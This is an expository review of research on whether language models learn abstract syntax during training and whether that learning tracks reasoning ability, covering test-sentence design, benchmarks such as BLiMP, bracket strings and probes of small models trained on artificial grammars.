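# Whether language models learn abstract syntax during training, and whether its emergence tracks reasoning ability

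## Grammar, reasoning and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developers set by running it over very large amounts of text and correcting its predictions. The developers never give it a grammar, yet language models write grammatical sentences, and linguists and computer scientists have spent most of a decade trying to find out exactly what the models have learned. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the subject in *The Grammar of Transformers* and concluded that the models have a nontrivial amount of knowledge about syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. Whether that knowledge is related to a model's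 ability to reason is a newer and much less settled question.

### How training works

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of some 250 studies, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might come out as six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. At each token the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually between 30,000 and 250,000 of them. Training then looks up which token really came next and scores the prediction. For a text of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, the score is

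loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch of text comes in. By Chang and Bergen's count a typical run had 100,000 to a million such steps.

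Perplexity, exp(loss / n), expresses the loss on a scale that is easier to interpret, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

Neither number measures grammar directly. Grammar affects them only as far as it helps the model predict tokens. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) use the sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". A model that treats "keys" as the subject will give more probability to "are" and less to "is", which slightly improves its prediction of one word out of twelve. Much of the rest of its predictive accuracy depends on vocabulary, facts and style, so perplexity can fall a long way while the model's grammar hardly improves. Chang and Bergen report that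 models with lower perplexity tend to be better at grammar when compared across model sizes, but that the relationship is unclear among models of the same size.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model as it was at that point in training. A researcher can give the same test to the checkpoints from step 1,000 and step 100,000 and see what changed. Most of what researchers know about when a model learns something comes from comparing checkpoints in this way.

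### Inside a transformer

The standard design for language models is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feedforward network. At each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give to the other tokens it has access to, and brings in information from the ones with high weight. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

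Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict the transformer as parallel streams, one per token, running from the bottom layer to the top, with heads and MLP blocks reading from and adding to them. The model converts the stream's final state into probabilities for the next token.

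Subject-verb agreement in the cabinet sentence depends on attention heads. To predict "are" after "cabinet", the model needs information at that position that the subject is plural. That information comes from "keys", several positions earlier. Only an attention head can move it to "cabinet", because an MLP block processes each position separately, though MLP blocks can use the information once it arrives.

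### Phrases, dependencies and two rules for making a question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, work with sentences like this one:

*My walrus who doesn't sing does move.*

"My walrus who doesn't sing does move" is stilted English because the researchers want every verb to have a visible auxiliary ("does", "doesn't"). The words group into nested phrases. "Who doesn't sing" is a clause inside "my walrus who doesn't sing", which is the subject of "does move". Dependencies link words that bear directly on one another, such as "walrus" and "move", "doesn't" and "sing", and "does" and "move". "Sing" and "does" are next to each other but have no dependency between them.

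English speakers turn "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving an auxiliary to the front. A rule based on word order might move the first auxiliary, producing the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" A hierarchical rule, based on how phrases nest, would move the main verb's auxiliary, producing "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

The two rules agree on most sentences. Both turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", because the first auxiliary is also the main one. If a learner has met only sentences like this, nobody can tell which rule it has learned. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would separate the rules, yet they all end up with the hierarchical one, so they must start with a bias towards it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

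McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 small neural networks on question formation and a second task, using only examples on which both rules agree, and then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. They left out test sentences whose two auxiliaries were the same, so the first word of a network's question showed which rule it had followed. Only networks built around the correct phrase structure of each sentence chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Chance also had a large effect. In one design, copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples picked the right first word anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time.

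Those were recurrent networks, an older design, and they learned only to produce the output sentence. Ahuja and colleagues later found that transformers trained to predict every token generalised hierarchically across five tasks, where other training objectives often failed. More natural data does not guarantee this result, however. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes models that were trained on speech addressed to children and then given six versions of a question to choose from. They chose the fully hierarchical versions only about a quarter of the time. Their most common choice was a hybrid that puts the wrong auxiliary at the front but removes the right one from the middle. For the walrus, this would be "Doesn't my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

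Question formation is the most famous case, but *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same test to passives and verb endings. For passives, the test is whether a model moves the object or the second noun to the front. For verb endings, it is whether the model makes the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun.

### What "abstract" adds

Knowledge of grammar is abstract when it applies whatever the words are. A model could get "The dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right just because "dogs" and "bark" often appear together in text, so researchers test for abstract knowledge with sentences where familiar word pairings can't help. Mahowald and colleagues cite experiments with nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", where the model must still choose "sleep" over "sleeps". Models did well at this in several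 languages. A stricter test uses invented words. After reading "the blick", a model should treat "blick" as a noun and find "I went to a blick" likelier than "I went to a dax", if it has seen "dax" only as a verb. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, managed this in part, and only after repeated examples.

Abstraction comes in degrees, and Mahowald and colleagues point out that people also rely on memorised phrases alongside rules. A fair test should measure how far a pattern extends beyond the words the model learned it from, without requiring the model to do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar words.

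Some test material comes from transformational grammar, the theory Chomsky set out in the 1950s. It gives each sentence a deep structure, which holds the basic relations of who did what to whom, and a surface structure, which is the form people say or write. Transformations lead from one to the other. "The formula was discovered by the scientist" and "The scientist discovered the formula" have different surface structures but share the same basic relations. Michelle Chen et al. (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, use pairs like this, with the plainer sentence standing in for the deep structure. Because the plainer sentence is itself ordinary written English, the comparison is between two surface structures.

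### Form and function

Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use a language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowing which strings are words, which endings go where, and how words make a sentence. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. The four they list are formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, planning a solution), knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and working out what other people think.

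Their neatest illustration is the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". The models they discuss could tell well-formed examples from ill-formed ones, but when also told that the syntax had got better, they often failed to conclude that the semantics had too. Much of what the article says about the limits of models, such as their trouble multiplying large numbers, describes systems that newer ones have far surpassed, but the distinction does not depend on those limits. It can apply even to the use of a single small word. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) tested how models use determiners such as "a" and "the", and found that predicting the right one, combining them freely with nouns and using them properly in a conversation did not always go together.

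There are still decent reasons to expect grammar and reasoning to go together. Both build complex structures from parts by rule, with some parts nested inside others. In *Separating logic and language* (2026), Hope Kean, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that a thought breaks down into "little atoms of logical propositions", which combine hierarchically much as words do. A network that had found a general way to handle nesting might use it for both. Language also contributes to reasoning during learning. Mahowald and colleagues note that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late, and that knowing number words is associated with being able to represent exact numbers.

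Kean does not think the resemblance proves much. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer programs and melodies also have parts within parts, but nobody takes this as evidence that people think in melodies. The paper's experiments are the most direct evidence that language and reasoning are separate in humans. The researchers scanned healthy adults and measured activity in the brain areas that respond to language. Reading sentences instead of lists of made-up words raised this activity by about 1.55 on their scale. Harder syllogisms, compared with easier ones, changed it by −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Working out a hidden rule for transforming lists of numbers had a small but detectable effect of 0.26.

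They also tested two patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language, caused by strokes or other brain injuries. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy people, and both scored well above average for their age on a standard geometric pattern puzzle. Two patients is a very small sample, but cases this severe are rare, and one clear case is enough to show that adult reasoning can survive without working grammar.

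*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews genetic and psychiatric conditions that show the opposite pattern, in which people reason poorly while their language is largely intact.

Some researchers dispute the separation. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, scanned 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language and found that language areas were active when they solved wordless picture puzzles. The effect was clearest when a story-completion task was compared with a picture-completion task. But those tasks differ in many ways besides linguistic structure, since a story has characters and events, and activity in an area does not show that the task needs it. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, objects on philosophical grounds, arguing that language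 creates thoughts in the first place. The evidence from the patients seems hard to reconcile with any strong version of that view, at least for adults.

Much of this may not apply to language models. The brain studies mostly concern minds that have finished learning, and Kean and colleagues say that theirs does not address how children learn to reason. The closest human evidence on that question probably comes from the deaf children in Fedorenko and colleagues' review, who spent years with little access to language but could still learn mathematics and reason about relations, with some delays. A language model can't learn to reason without language, because it learns only from text. Its design also doesn't force it to handle grammar and reasoning separately. Mahowald and colleagues guess that a model good at both would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for each. Researchers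 have begun to look for these mechanisms in models' circuits, the small parts of a model that suffice for a given task.

### One claim, four questions

Michelle Chen et al. report that structural information grows in a model's representations in step with its success on complex reasoning tasks, and they suggest that reasoning may require such information. That sentence packs together several things that need separate evidence:

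1. Do models learn abstract structure at all?
2. When in training do they learn it?
3. Does its growth go with growth in reasoning?
4. Does reasoning depend on it?

Testing a finished model can show whether it has learned grammar, but not when in training it did so. Even whether it has learned grammar is hard to establish. Researchers may find that they can read a grammatical property off a model's vectors, but Graichen and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the property in its predictions. Showing that requires intervening on the model and observing what changes, which only 19% of the studies in their review did.

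Knowing when grammar appears is not enough to tell whether it develops along with reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2, a model with public checkpoints, and found that it passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training. On tasks about a character's false beliefs, its scores took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance. For most of the training between those two points, grammar scores were nearly flat while false-belief scores were still erratic.

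The most likely mistake is to conclude that one ability depends on another because the two improve together. Almost everything about a model improves during training, so almost any two measurements will rise together, whether or not either influences the other. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with aphasia, where worse language often comes with worse scores on other mental tasks. Kean and colleagues attribute this to the brain areas involved being close together, so that a stroke often damages both. They trust cases where one ability survives without the other far more than cases where both decline.

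A missing correlation would not rule out dependence either. If a model needs grammar before it can begin to reason, and learns most of its grammar early, its grammar score will barely change while its reasoning improves. An experiment that damaged a model's grammar and lowered its reasoning scores would also be ambiguous, because reasoning tests are usually written in sentences. In Kean and colleagues' scans, the language areas responded to syllogisms about as strongly as to ordinary sentences of similar length, but did not respond more when the logic got harder. A model with damaged grammar might therefore fail a word problem because it cannot reason or because it cannot read the question.

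## Writing test sentences that differ only in structure

To test whether a model has learned structure, researchers need material that varies in structure and little else. They mostly use four kinds. A transformation pair is a sentence and a reworked version of it, such as an active sentence and its passive. A minimal pair is an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differs from it in a single feature. Bracket strings have nesting but no words. Sentences with invented or mismatched words keep the grammar but remove most of the meaning.

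In a minimal pair, only one sentence is correct, so researchers can check whether a model gives it more probability. This doesn't work for transformation pairs, because both sentences are normally grammatical. Researchers have to compare the model's internal vectors for the two sentences or ask the model to produce the second from the first. But transformation pairs can test whether a model connects two forms of the same sentence, which minimal pairs hardly do.

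### Ten transformations

Michelle Chen et al. built a dataset of 22,981 transformation pairs. Of these, 19,100 apply one transformation, and 3,881 apply two in a row. There are ten single transformations in five families:

| Family | Variants | Pairs | Base | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraposition | 1 | 1,999 | The book on the table disappeared. | The book disappeared on the table. |
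| I-movement (questions) | 1 | 1,917 | She can swim. | Can she swim? |
| Passive | 3 | 5,202 | The scientist discovered the formula. | The formula was discovered by the scientist. |
| Raising | 3 | 5,982 | It seems that John is happy. | John seems to be happy. |
| V-movement | 2 | 4,000 | The children; to play outside. | The children play outside. |

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, wrote the sentences. Each prompt described one transformation, gave a few examples and listed words to use, which the researchers drew from the vocabulary of TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. The researchers had the model write both sentences in a pair together so that they would be consistent. They asked for about 2,000 pairs for each single transformation and 500 for each combination, then removed duplicates and examples with repetitions or irrelevant tokens. They don't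 mention having people check the sentences.

Each of the eight combinations chains two operations. For example, "The baker took the muffin away" becomes "The muffin was taken away by the baker", which becomes "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" Michelle Chen et al. use these chains to test whether a fine-tuned model can combine operations in new ways.

They also define the setup formally. Let S be the set of all sentences, divided into R + 1 sets that do not overlap, Ω₁ to Ω_R₊₁. Each of the first R sets has one function,

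F_r : Ω_r → S

which carries out a transformation on any sentence in that set. The last set, Ω_R₊₁, is absorbing: no further transformation applies to its members. Transforming a sentence therefore leads either to one of the first R sets, where another transformation can follow, or to the absorbing set, where the chain stops. This is true by construction, since every sentence belongs to some set.

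The dataset fits the definition only loosely. Each set has one function, which allows each sentence exactly one transformation, but "The student from the university wrote the essay", which the dataset lists for extraposition, could also become a passive. The paper's example of an absorbing state is a passive sentence, which can't be made passive again, yet the dataset also turns passives into questions. Two of the raising variants are inverses, so a chain could alternate between them forever. One turns "It seems that John is happy" into "John seems to be happy", and the other turns "Mary seems to be tired" into "It seems that Mary is tired".

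The ten labels also cover fewer than ten different operations. The first and third passive variants have the same pattern. The example for the second changes "I consider him intelligent" to "I consider him to be intelligent", which isn't a passive, although a chain with the same label does contain a real passive.

### What else changes in a pair

Most of these transformations change the words as well as the structure. The passive adds two words, "was" and "by", so a model could tell passives from actives by spotting them, without grasping how the sentences are related. Raising drops "it" and "that" and replaces "is" with "to be".

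Some pairs also change the meaning. One of the raising examples in the prompt pairs "It appears that the weather will improve" with "The weather appears to improve", which loses the future tense. DeepSeek-V3 had this example to copy from, so its output may well repeat the error. In a chain that the researchers print, "the chef placed the ingredients" similarly becomes "The chef seems to place the ingredients", which should be "to have placed" to keep the past tense.

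Extraposition is worse because moving a phrase can change what it describes. The phrase "on the table" identifies the book in "The book on the table disappeared", but it gives the location of the disappearance in "The book disappeared on the table". Applying extraposition and then the passive produces "The essay was written from the university by the student", in which "from the university" no longer describes where the student comes from.

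V-movement has a different problem, because "The children; to play outside" is a fragment, while its counterpart is a full sentence without the semicolon. Question formation is probably the cleanest of the five, because "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" contain the same three words. But these two also differ in punctuation and capitalization, and one is a statement while the other is a question.

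Michelle Chen et al. track structure with embedding distance, a single number for how far apart a model's averaged vectors for two sentences are. Extra words, a lost tense or a new meaning could each affect that number, so the sentences need to differ only in structure.

### Minimal pairs

To score a model on a minimal pair, a researcher adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and checks whether the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Probability and grammaticality are different things, however, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when one can stand in for the other. They start from messages that people might want to express:

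P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here s is the sentence, the sum runs over all messages m, and g is 1 if the message is expressed grammatically and 0 if it is expressed with an error. A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people rarely want to say it. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people on Earth mostly write about one moon.

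Hu and colleagues therefore require that the bad sentence in a minimal pair almost certainly be an attempt at the same message as the good one, and that it differ from the good one by exactly one error. Critics of minimal pairs argue that a model should be able to judge a sentence on its own, as people can. The equation suggests that raw probabilities can't be used this way, because a likely message with a mistake in it can easily have a higher probability than an unlikely message without one. Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese and confirmed that probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly when the sentences aren't compared in pairs.

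*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard collection of such pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, which cover 12 phenomena from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". Linguists wrote the templates, and scripts filled them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. The two sentences in a pair have equal length and either differ in one vocabulary item, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", or have the same words in a different order. Twenty people judged a sample of five pairs from each set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6%.

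BLiMP's format limits what it can cover. "Lori helped her" is grammatical, but "her" can't refer to Lori. A pair of sentences can't express that restriction, so BLiMP leaves out two of the three classic principles on what pronouns and names can refer to. It also leaves out most ellipsis, because omitting words changes the length. It includes passives only to test which verbs allow them, and a typical bad sentence is "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". A model could score perfectly on these without connecting any passive to its active version.

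Graichen and colleagues found that the best models in their review matched or beat individual human accuracy in 7 of the 11 BLiMP categories they compared. They warn that the overall score gives equal weight to cases that differ a lot in difficulty and importance.

Zorro is a simpler relative of BLiMP for models trained on only as much language as a young child hears. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) describes it as 23 sets of 2,000 pairs covering 13 phenomena. Its designers took the words from the vocabulary of BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that they used only words that are single tokens for the model and balanced word frequency across three training corpora. These controls are worthwhile because an earlier study of agreement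 found 100% accuracy on "is" but only about 60% on rarer verbs such as "swims".

Most of the test sentences in Zorro and BLiMP can be judged correctly without any grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote one simple rule for each set, based only on the presence or position of particular words. One Zorro set, for example, can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". The rules scored 84.35% on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro, where they were perfect on 14 of the 23 sets.

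This shows that a high score doesn't require knowledge of structure, but not that language models use such rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could see the right answers when they wrote their rules, whereas a language model isn't given them. Warstadt and colleagues tested a baseline model that predicts each word from only the previous four. It scored 61.2% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50% and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. Even so, if the first noun agrees with the verb in every sentence of a test set, the score doesn't show whether a model has found the subject or just the first noun.

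Templates also produce some strange sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally strange. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because implausibility may interact with the grammatical contrast. They recommend LI-Adger, a set of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight plausible handwritten examples of each and ratings from many speakers. One group contains "Melissa seems to be happy", "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems that is happy". Speakers rated the first two highly and the third very low. The first two show the same raising pattern as the dataset of Michelle Chen et al., and the third is an ungrammatical mixture of them, so the group can provide both a transformation pair and a minimal pair.

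Another remedy is to start from sentences that people really wrote. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) took parsed sentences in 101 languages and changed one word in each to break agreement, producing over 128,000 pairs. So far the method covers only agreement. It also needs a check on each language. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so the "broken" sentence would often be correct.

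### Rare constructions

A model can't get a construction right by relying on familiar phrases if the construction hardly ever occurs in text, which is why linguists like parasitic gaps. The sentence "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely" has two gaps where "who" could have stood, one after "about" and one after "damage". English normally forbids a gap inside a subject like "the story about", and permits this one only because of the second gap.

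*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports that in early results, all of the eight models except LLaMA gave the ungrammatical version more probability in the vast majority of cases. This was partly due to the test sentences. One item compared the word "you" (no gap) with the word "soon" (gap). GPT-2's surprisal, the negative log probability of a word, was 4 bits for "you" and 23 for "soon". A difference that large probably reflects how common the words are more than it reflects gaps.

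Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) wrote cleaner sentences for *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, producing 33 usable items in eight versions each. On the old comparison, changing the sentences alone raised GPT-2's accuracy from 5.6% to 51.5%. They then changed only "who" to "that" and measured surprisal at identical words later in the sentence. GPT-2's surprisal changed in the right direction in all four combinations of gaps. This is good evidence that the model links "who" with a gap, but weaker evidence for the special exception, since a gap after "that" is wrong in any case.

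Parasitic gaps may no longer be hard for later models. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) found GPT-4 nearly perfect on them in English when asked for judgments. The same may not be true of small models. Broad benchmarks often average hard items of this type with easier ones, so *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduces PoSH-Bench, a separate collection for constructions that linguists argue about. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model trained on 10 million words scored 81% on BLiMP, a broad benchmark, while a GPT-2 design trained on the same amount scored 65% on PoSH-Bench. The two models differ in design, so the difficulty of the tests may explain only part of that gap.

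### Brackets

Bracket strings avoid most of the trouble with words because they have no meaning and contain no familiar phrases. A short program can also determine whether a string nests correctly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, generated 1,024 pairs of 32-symbol strings for each of three languages, which had one, two and three kinds of bracket. They made the incorrect string in each pair by swapping two neighbouring symbols in the second half of the correct one, so both strings contain the same symbols and begin the same way.

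The swap often puts two symbols next to each other that are never neighbours in a correct string. For example, swapping the middle two symbols of `()[]` gives `([)]`, where `[` comes directly before `)`. This pair is impossible in a correct string because a closing bracket right after an opening one must match it. A model that had learned only which symbols can be neighbours would reject the string without tracking nesting. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest this as one reason their models learned the bracket task so early in training. Their other suggestion is that the models copied patterns from earlier in the string.

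Some swaps avoid this flaw. With only one kind of bracket, any two symbols can be neighbours in a correct string, so a model usually has to keep count to spot the error. With two kinds, swapping the last two symbols of `([()])` gives `([())]`. Each neighbouring pair in the new string also occurs in some correct string, and the round and square brackets balance if counted separately. The string is still wrong because the second `)` comes while `[` is open. A test made up only of swaps like this one would measure nesting much better, and a program could select them automatically.

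### Invented and mismatched words

Sentences with real grammar but senseless content, often called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem, fall between brackets and ordinary English. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) makes them from 750 human-written sentences by replacing content words with invented ones of the same length and with similar letter and sound patterns, leaving function words, punctuation and word order unchanged. The researchers also made versions with just one invented noun, verb or adjective to see which replacement made a difference.

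Models often split invented words into unfamiliar fragments, which is a drawback of using them. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) instead shuffles real words within narrow grammatical classes, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs. This keeps agreement intact but can easily put "slept" where the sentence needs a verb that takes an object.

Removing meaning from the sentences lowers performance. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars based on nesting with grammars based on word position. In ordinary English, models did better on the grammars based on nesting. This advantage shrank with Jabberwocky sentences but persisted in every model, so it can't come entirely from familiar text.

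Testing with rare words is a milder version of the same test. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words, the last group occurring roughly once in 6 to 60 million words. The sentences with very rare words were much less probable than those with common words, but the seven base models' accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on them. Accuracy on agreement held up, and in some cases improved. It fell more where the right answer depends on a fact about the particular word, such as whether "loll" can be passive. This seems to limit what any test with unfamiliar words can show, since a model may fail because it has not learned the verb.

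### One item with its controls

A well-controlled item needs more than two sentences. In the base sentence below, either noun can name the one who thanks, so the roles can be switched without producing nonsense.

| Sentence | Words | Form | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher thanked the student. | 5 | active (base) | teacher thanks student |
| The student was thanked by the teacher. | 7 | passive | same |
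| The teacher expressed gratitude to the student. | 7 | active | nearly the same |
| The student was waiting by the teacher. | 7 | active | different |
| The student thanked the teacher. | 5 | active | roles reversed |
| The teacher was thanked by the student. | 7 | passive | roles reversed |

Suppose a measure puts the passive further from the base than it puts "The teacher expressed gratitude to the student". The two sentences describe about the same event, and both have seven words (a careful researcher would match tokens too), so length can't explain the difference. The added "was" and "by" could still explain it. "The student was waiting by the teacher" is active, but it has both words in the same positions and differs from the passive only in its verb. If it is also closer to the base than the passive is, despite describing a different event, the added words are not a good explanation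 either. If it is further from the base than the passive is, the result is ambiguous, because the different event might be the cause.

The last two sentences help separate form from meaning. If a model's vectors mainly reflect form, the two passives should be close together, and "The student was waiting by the teacher" should be closer to the actives than to the passives. If the vectors mainly reflect who did what to whom, each passive should be closest to the active sentence about the same event. An item made only of the first two sentences, like those in the dataset of Michelle Chen et al., can't distinguish these possibilities.

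For a probability test, each item also needs an ungrammatical counterpart, such as "The student was smiled by the teacher", and a version with invented words, such as "The florp gimbled the dask" and "The dask was gimbled by the florp". The test needs many different verbs and nouns, because any one word could have quirks of its own.

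## Training small models on artificial grammars

Training a small model from scratch on strings from an invented grammar avoids two problems that arise with ordinary text. A model trained on ordinary text was trained on a vast number of sentences, and however carefully researchers choose their test sentences, nobody can be sure which training sentences helped it. Linguists also disagree about the right structure for many English sentences, so there is no complete answer key. With an invented grammar, a program builds every string by known rules, so researchers know its true structure, and the model has been trained on no other text that could have supplied the answer.

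Sentences from an artificial grammar have no meaning that could reveal their structure. Researchers look for structure in a model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the model's internal vectors. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which probes for sentence structure did much worse on grammatical nonsense than on ordinary sentences, which suggests that they had partly relied on meaning.

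### A grammar small enough to work by hand

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a sequence of others. Here is one with three hidden symbols, S, A and B, and two letters, x and y:

- S → A B, or B A
- A → x y, or x y x
- B → y x, or x x

The grammar generates a string by starting with S and replacing hidden symbols until only letters remain. For example, S might become A B, and if A becomes x y x and B becomes y x, the result is x y x y x. The grammar can produce eight strings. A model's training data would contain only their letters, without the hidden symbols or phrase boundaries.

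Working backwards from the letters is harder. A reader going from left to right might take the opening x y as a complete A, but the remaining x y x is then another A, and no rule combines two As. Dynamic programming avoids such dead ends by working out what every short stretch could be, storing the answers and using them to work out longer stretches.

Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if symbol a can produce the letters from position i + 1 to position j, and 0 if it can't. For a rule a → b c,

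DP(i, j, a) = 1 if some k between i and j gives DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k, j, c) = 1

A rule with three symbols on the right needs two dividing points instead of one, and each letter simply produces itself. For x y x y x, the table comes out like this:

| i, j | Letters | Hidden symbols with DP = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | x y | A |
| 1, 3 | y x | B |
| 2, 4 | x y | A |
| 3, 5 | y x | B |
| 0, 3 | x y x | A |
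| 1, 4 | y x y | none |
| 2, 5 | x y x | A |
| 0, 4 | x y x y | none |
| 1, 5 | y x y x | none |
| 0, 5 | x y x y x | S |

The whole string is an S because an A can cover the first three letters and a B the last two. Those three entries belong to the string's tree. The other four hidden symbols in the table can each cover part of the string, but they don't fit into a tree that covers all of it.

Keeping track of phrases also helps a model predict the next letter. After x y x y, the next letter must be x. In other strings, y is followed by another y or ends the string, so the previous letter alone doesn't determine what comes next. With only eight strings, though, a model could memorise them all.

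### Hidden symbols in a trained model

The hardest grammar in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) can produce more than 10⁸⁰ strings by the paper's estimate, which makes memorising them impossible. Half the strings are longer than about 247 letters. The grammar has seven levels, from a single root symbol down to the letters, with three symbols on each level below the root. Each symbol above the letters has three or four rules, each of which replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level. Because there are so few symbols, the same short stretch of letters can come from many different phrases. A grammar taken from parsed English text is much easier to learn. Its strings average 28 tokens, and a model with about 100,000 weights learned it well.

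They trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 86 million weights, on 4.9 billion letters of freshly generated strings. Then they gave it the first 50 letters of new strings, let it write the rest, and checked the completions with dynamic programming. Most followed the rules perfectly. On the hard grammars, versions that encode the distance between two positions did better than the original GPT-2, which encodes each position's absolute place in the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between predicted and true next-letter probabilities and is zero for a perfect match. On the hardest grammar, it averaged 0.00455 for the original and 0.00043 for one of these versions.

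This success depended on clean input. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each letter in the opening with 15% probability, only about 30% of completions fitted the original opening. Adding errors to the training data raised that to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error.

To find out whether the models had recovered the hidden symbols, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's vectors. For each letter, the probes had to name the hidden symbol above it on every level and determine whether a phrase ended there. These are the accuracies on the hardest grammar for the better of the two models just compared, next to those for a network with random weights:

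| Level | Symbol, trained | Symbol, random weights | Phrase end, trained | Phrase end, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the letters) | 100% | 71.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 49.9% | 98.8% | 85.6% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 44.6% | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 59.1% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 93.5% | 68.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The results for symbols are impressive at every level. Those for phrase ends mean little near the root, where phrases are so long that a probe can score over 99% by almost always answering "no". These probes could also combine vectors from the whole string, so they, rather than the model, might have done some of the parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tried probes that used only the vectors at or right next to a phrase end, and these still recovered the hidden symbol there.

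This is the kind of information that dynamic programming stores. In the small example, a model would store "the last two letters are a B" near position 5 and "the first three are an A" near position 3. To identify the whole string as an S, it would have to move the information from position 3 to position 5. Attention in the trained models tended to go from the end of one phrase to the end of a neighbouring one, even after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance.

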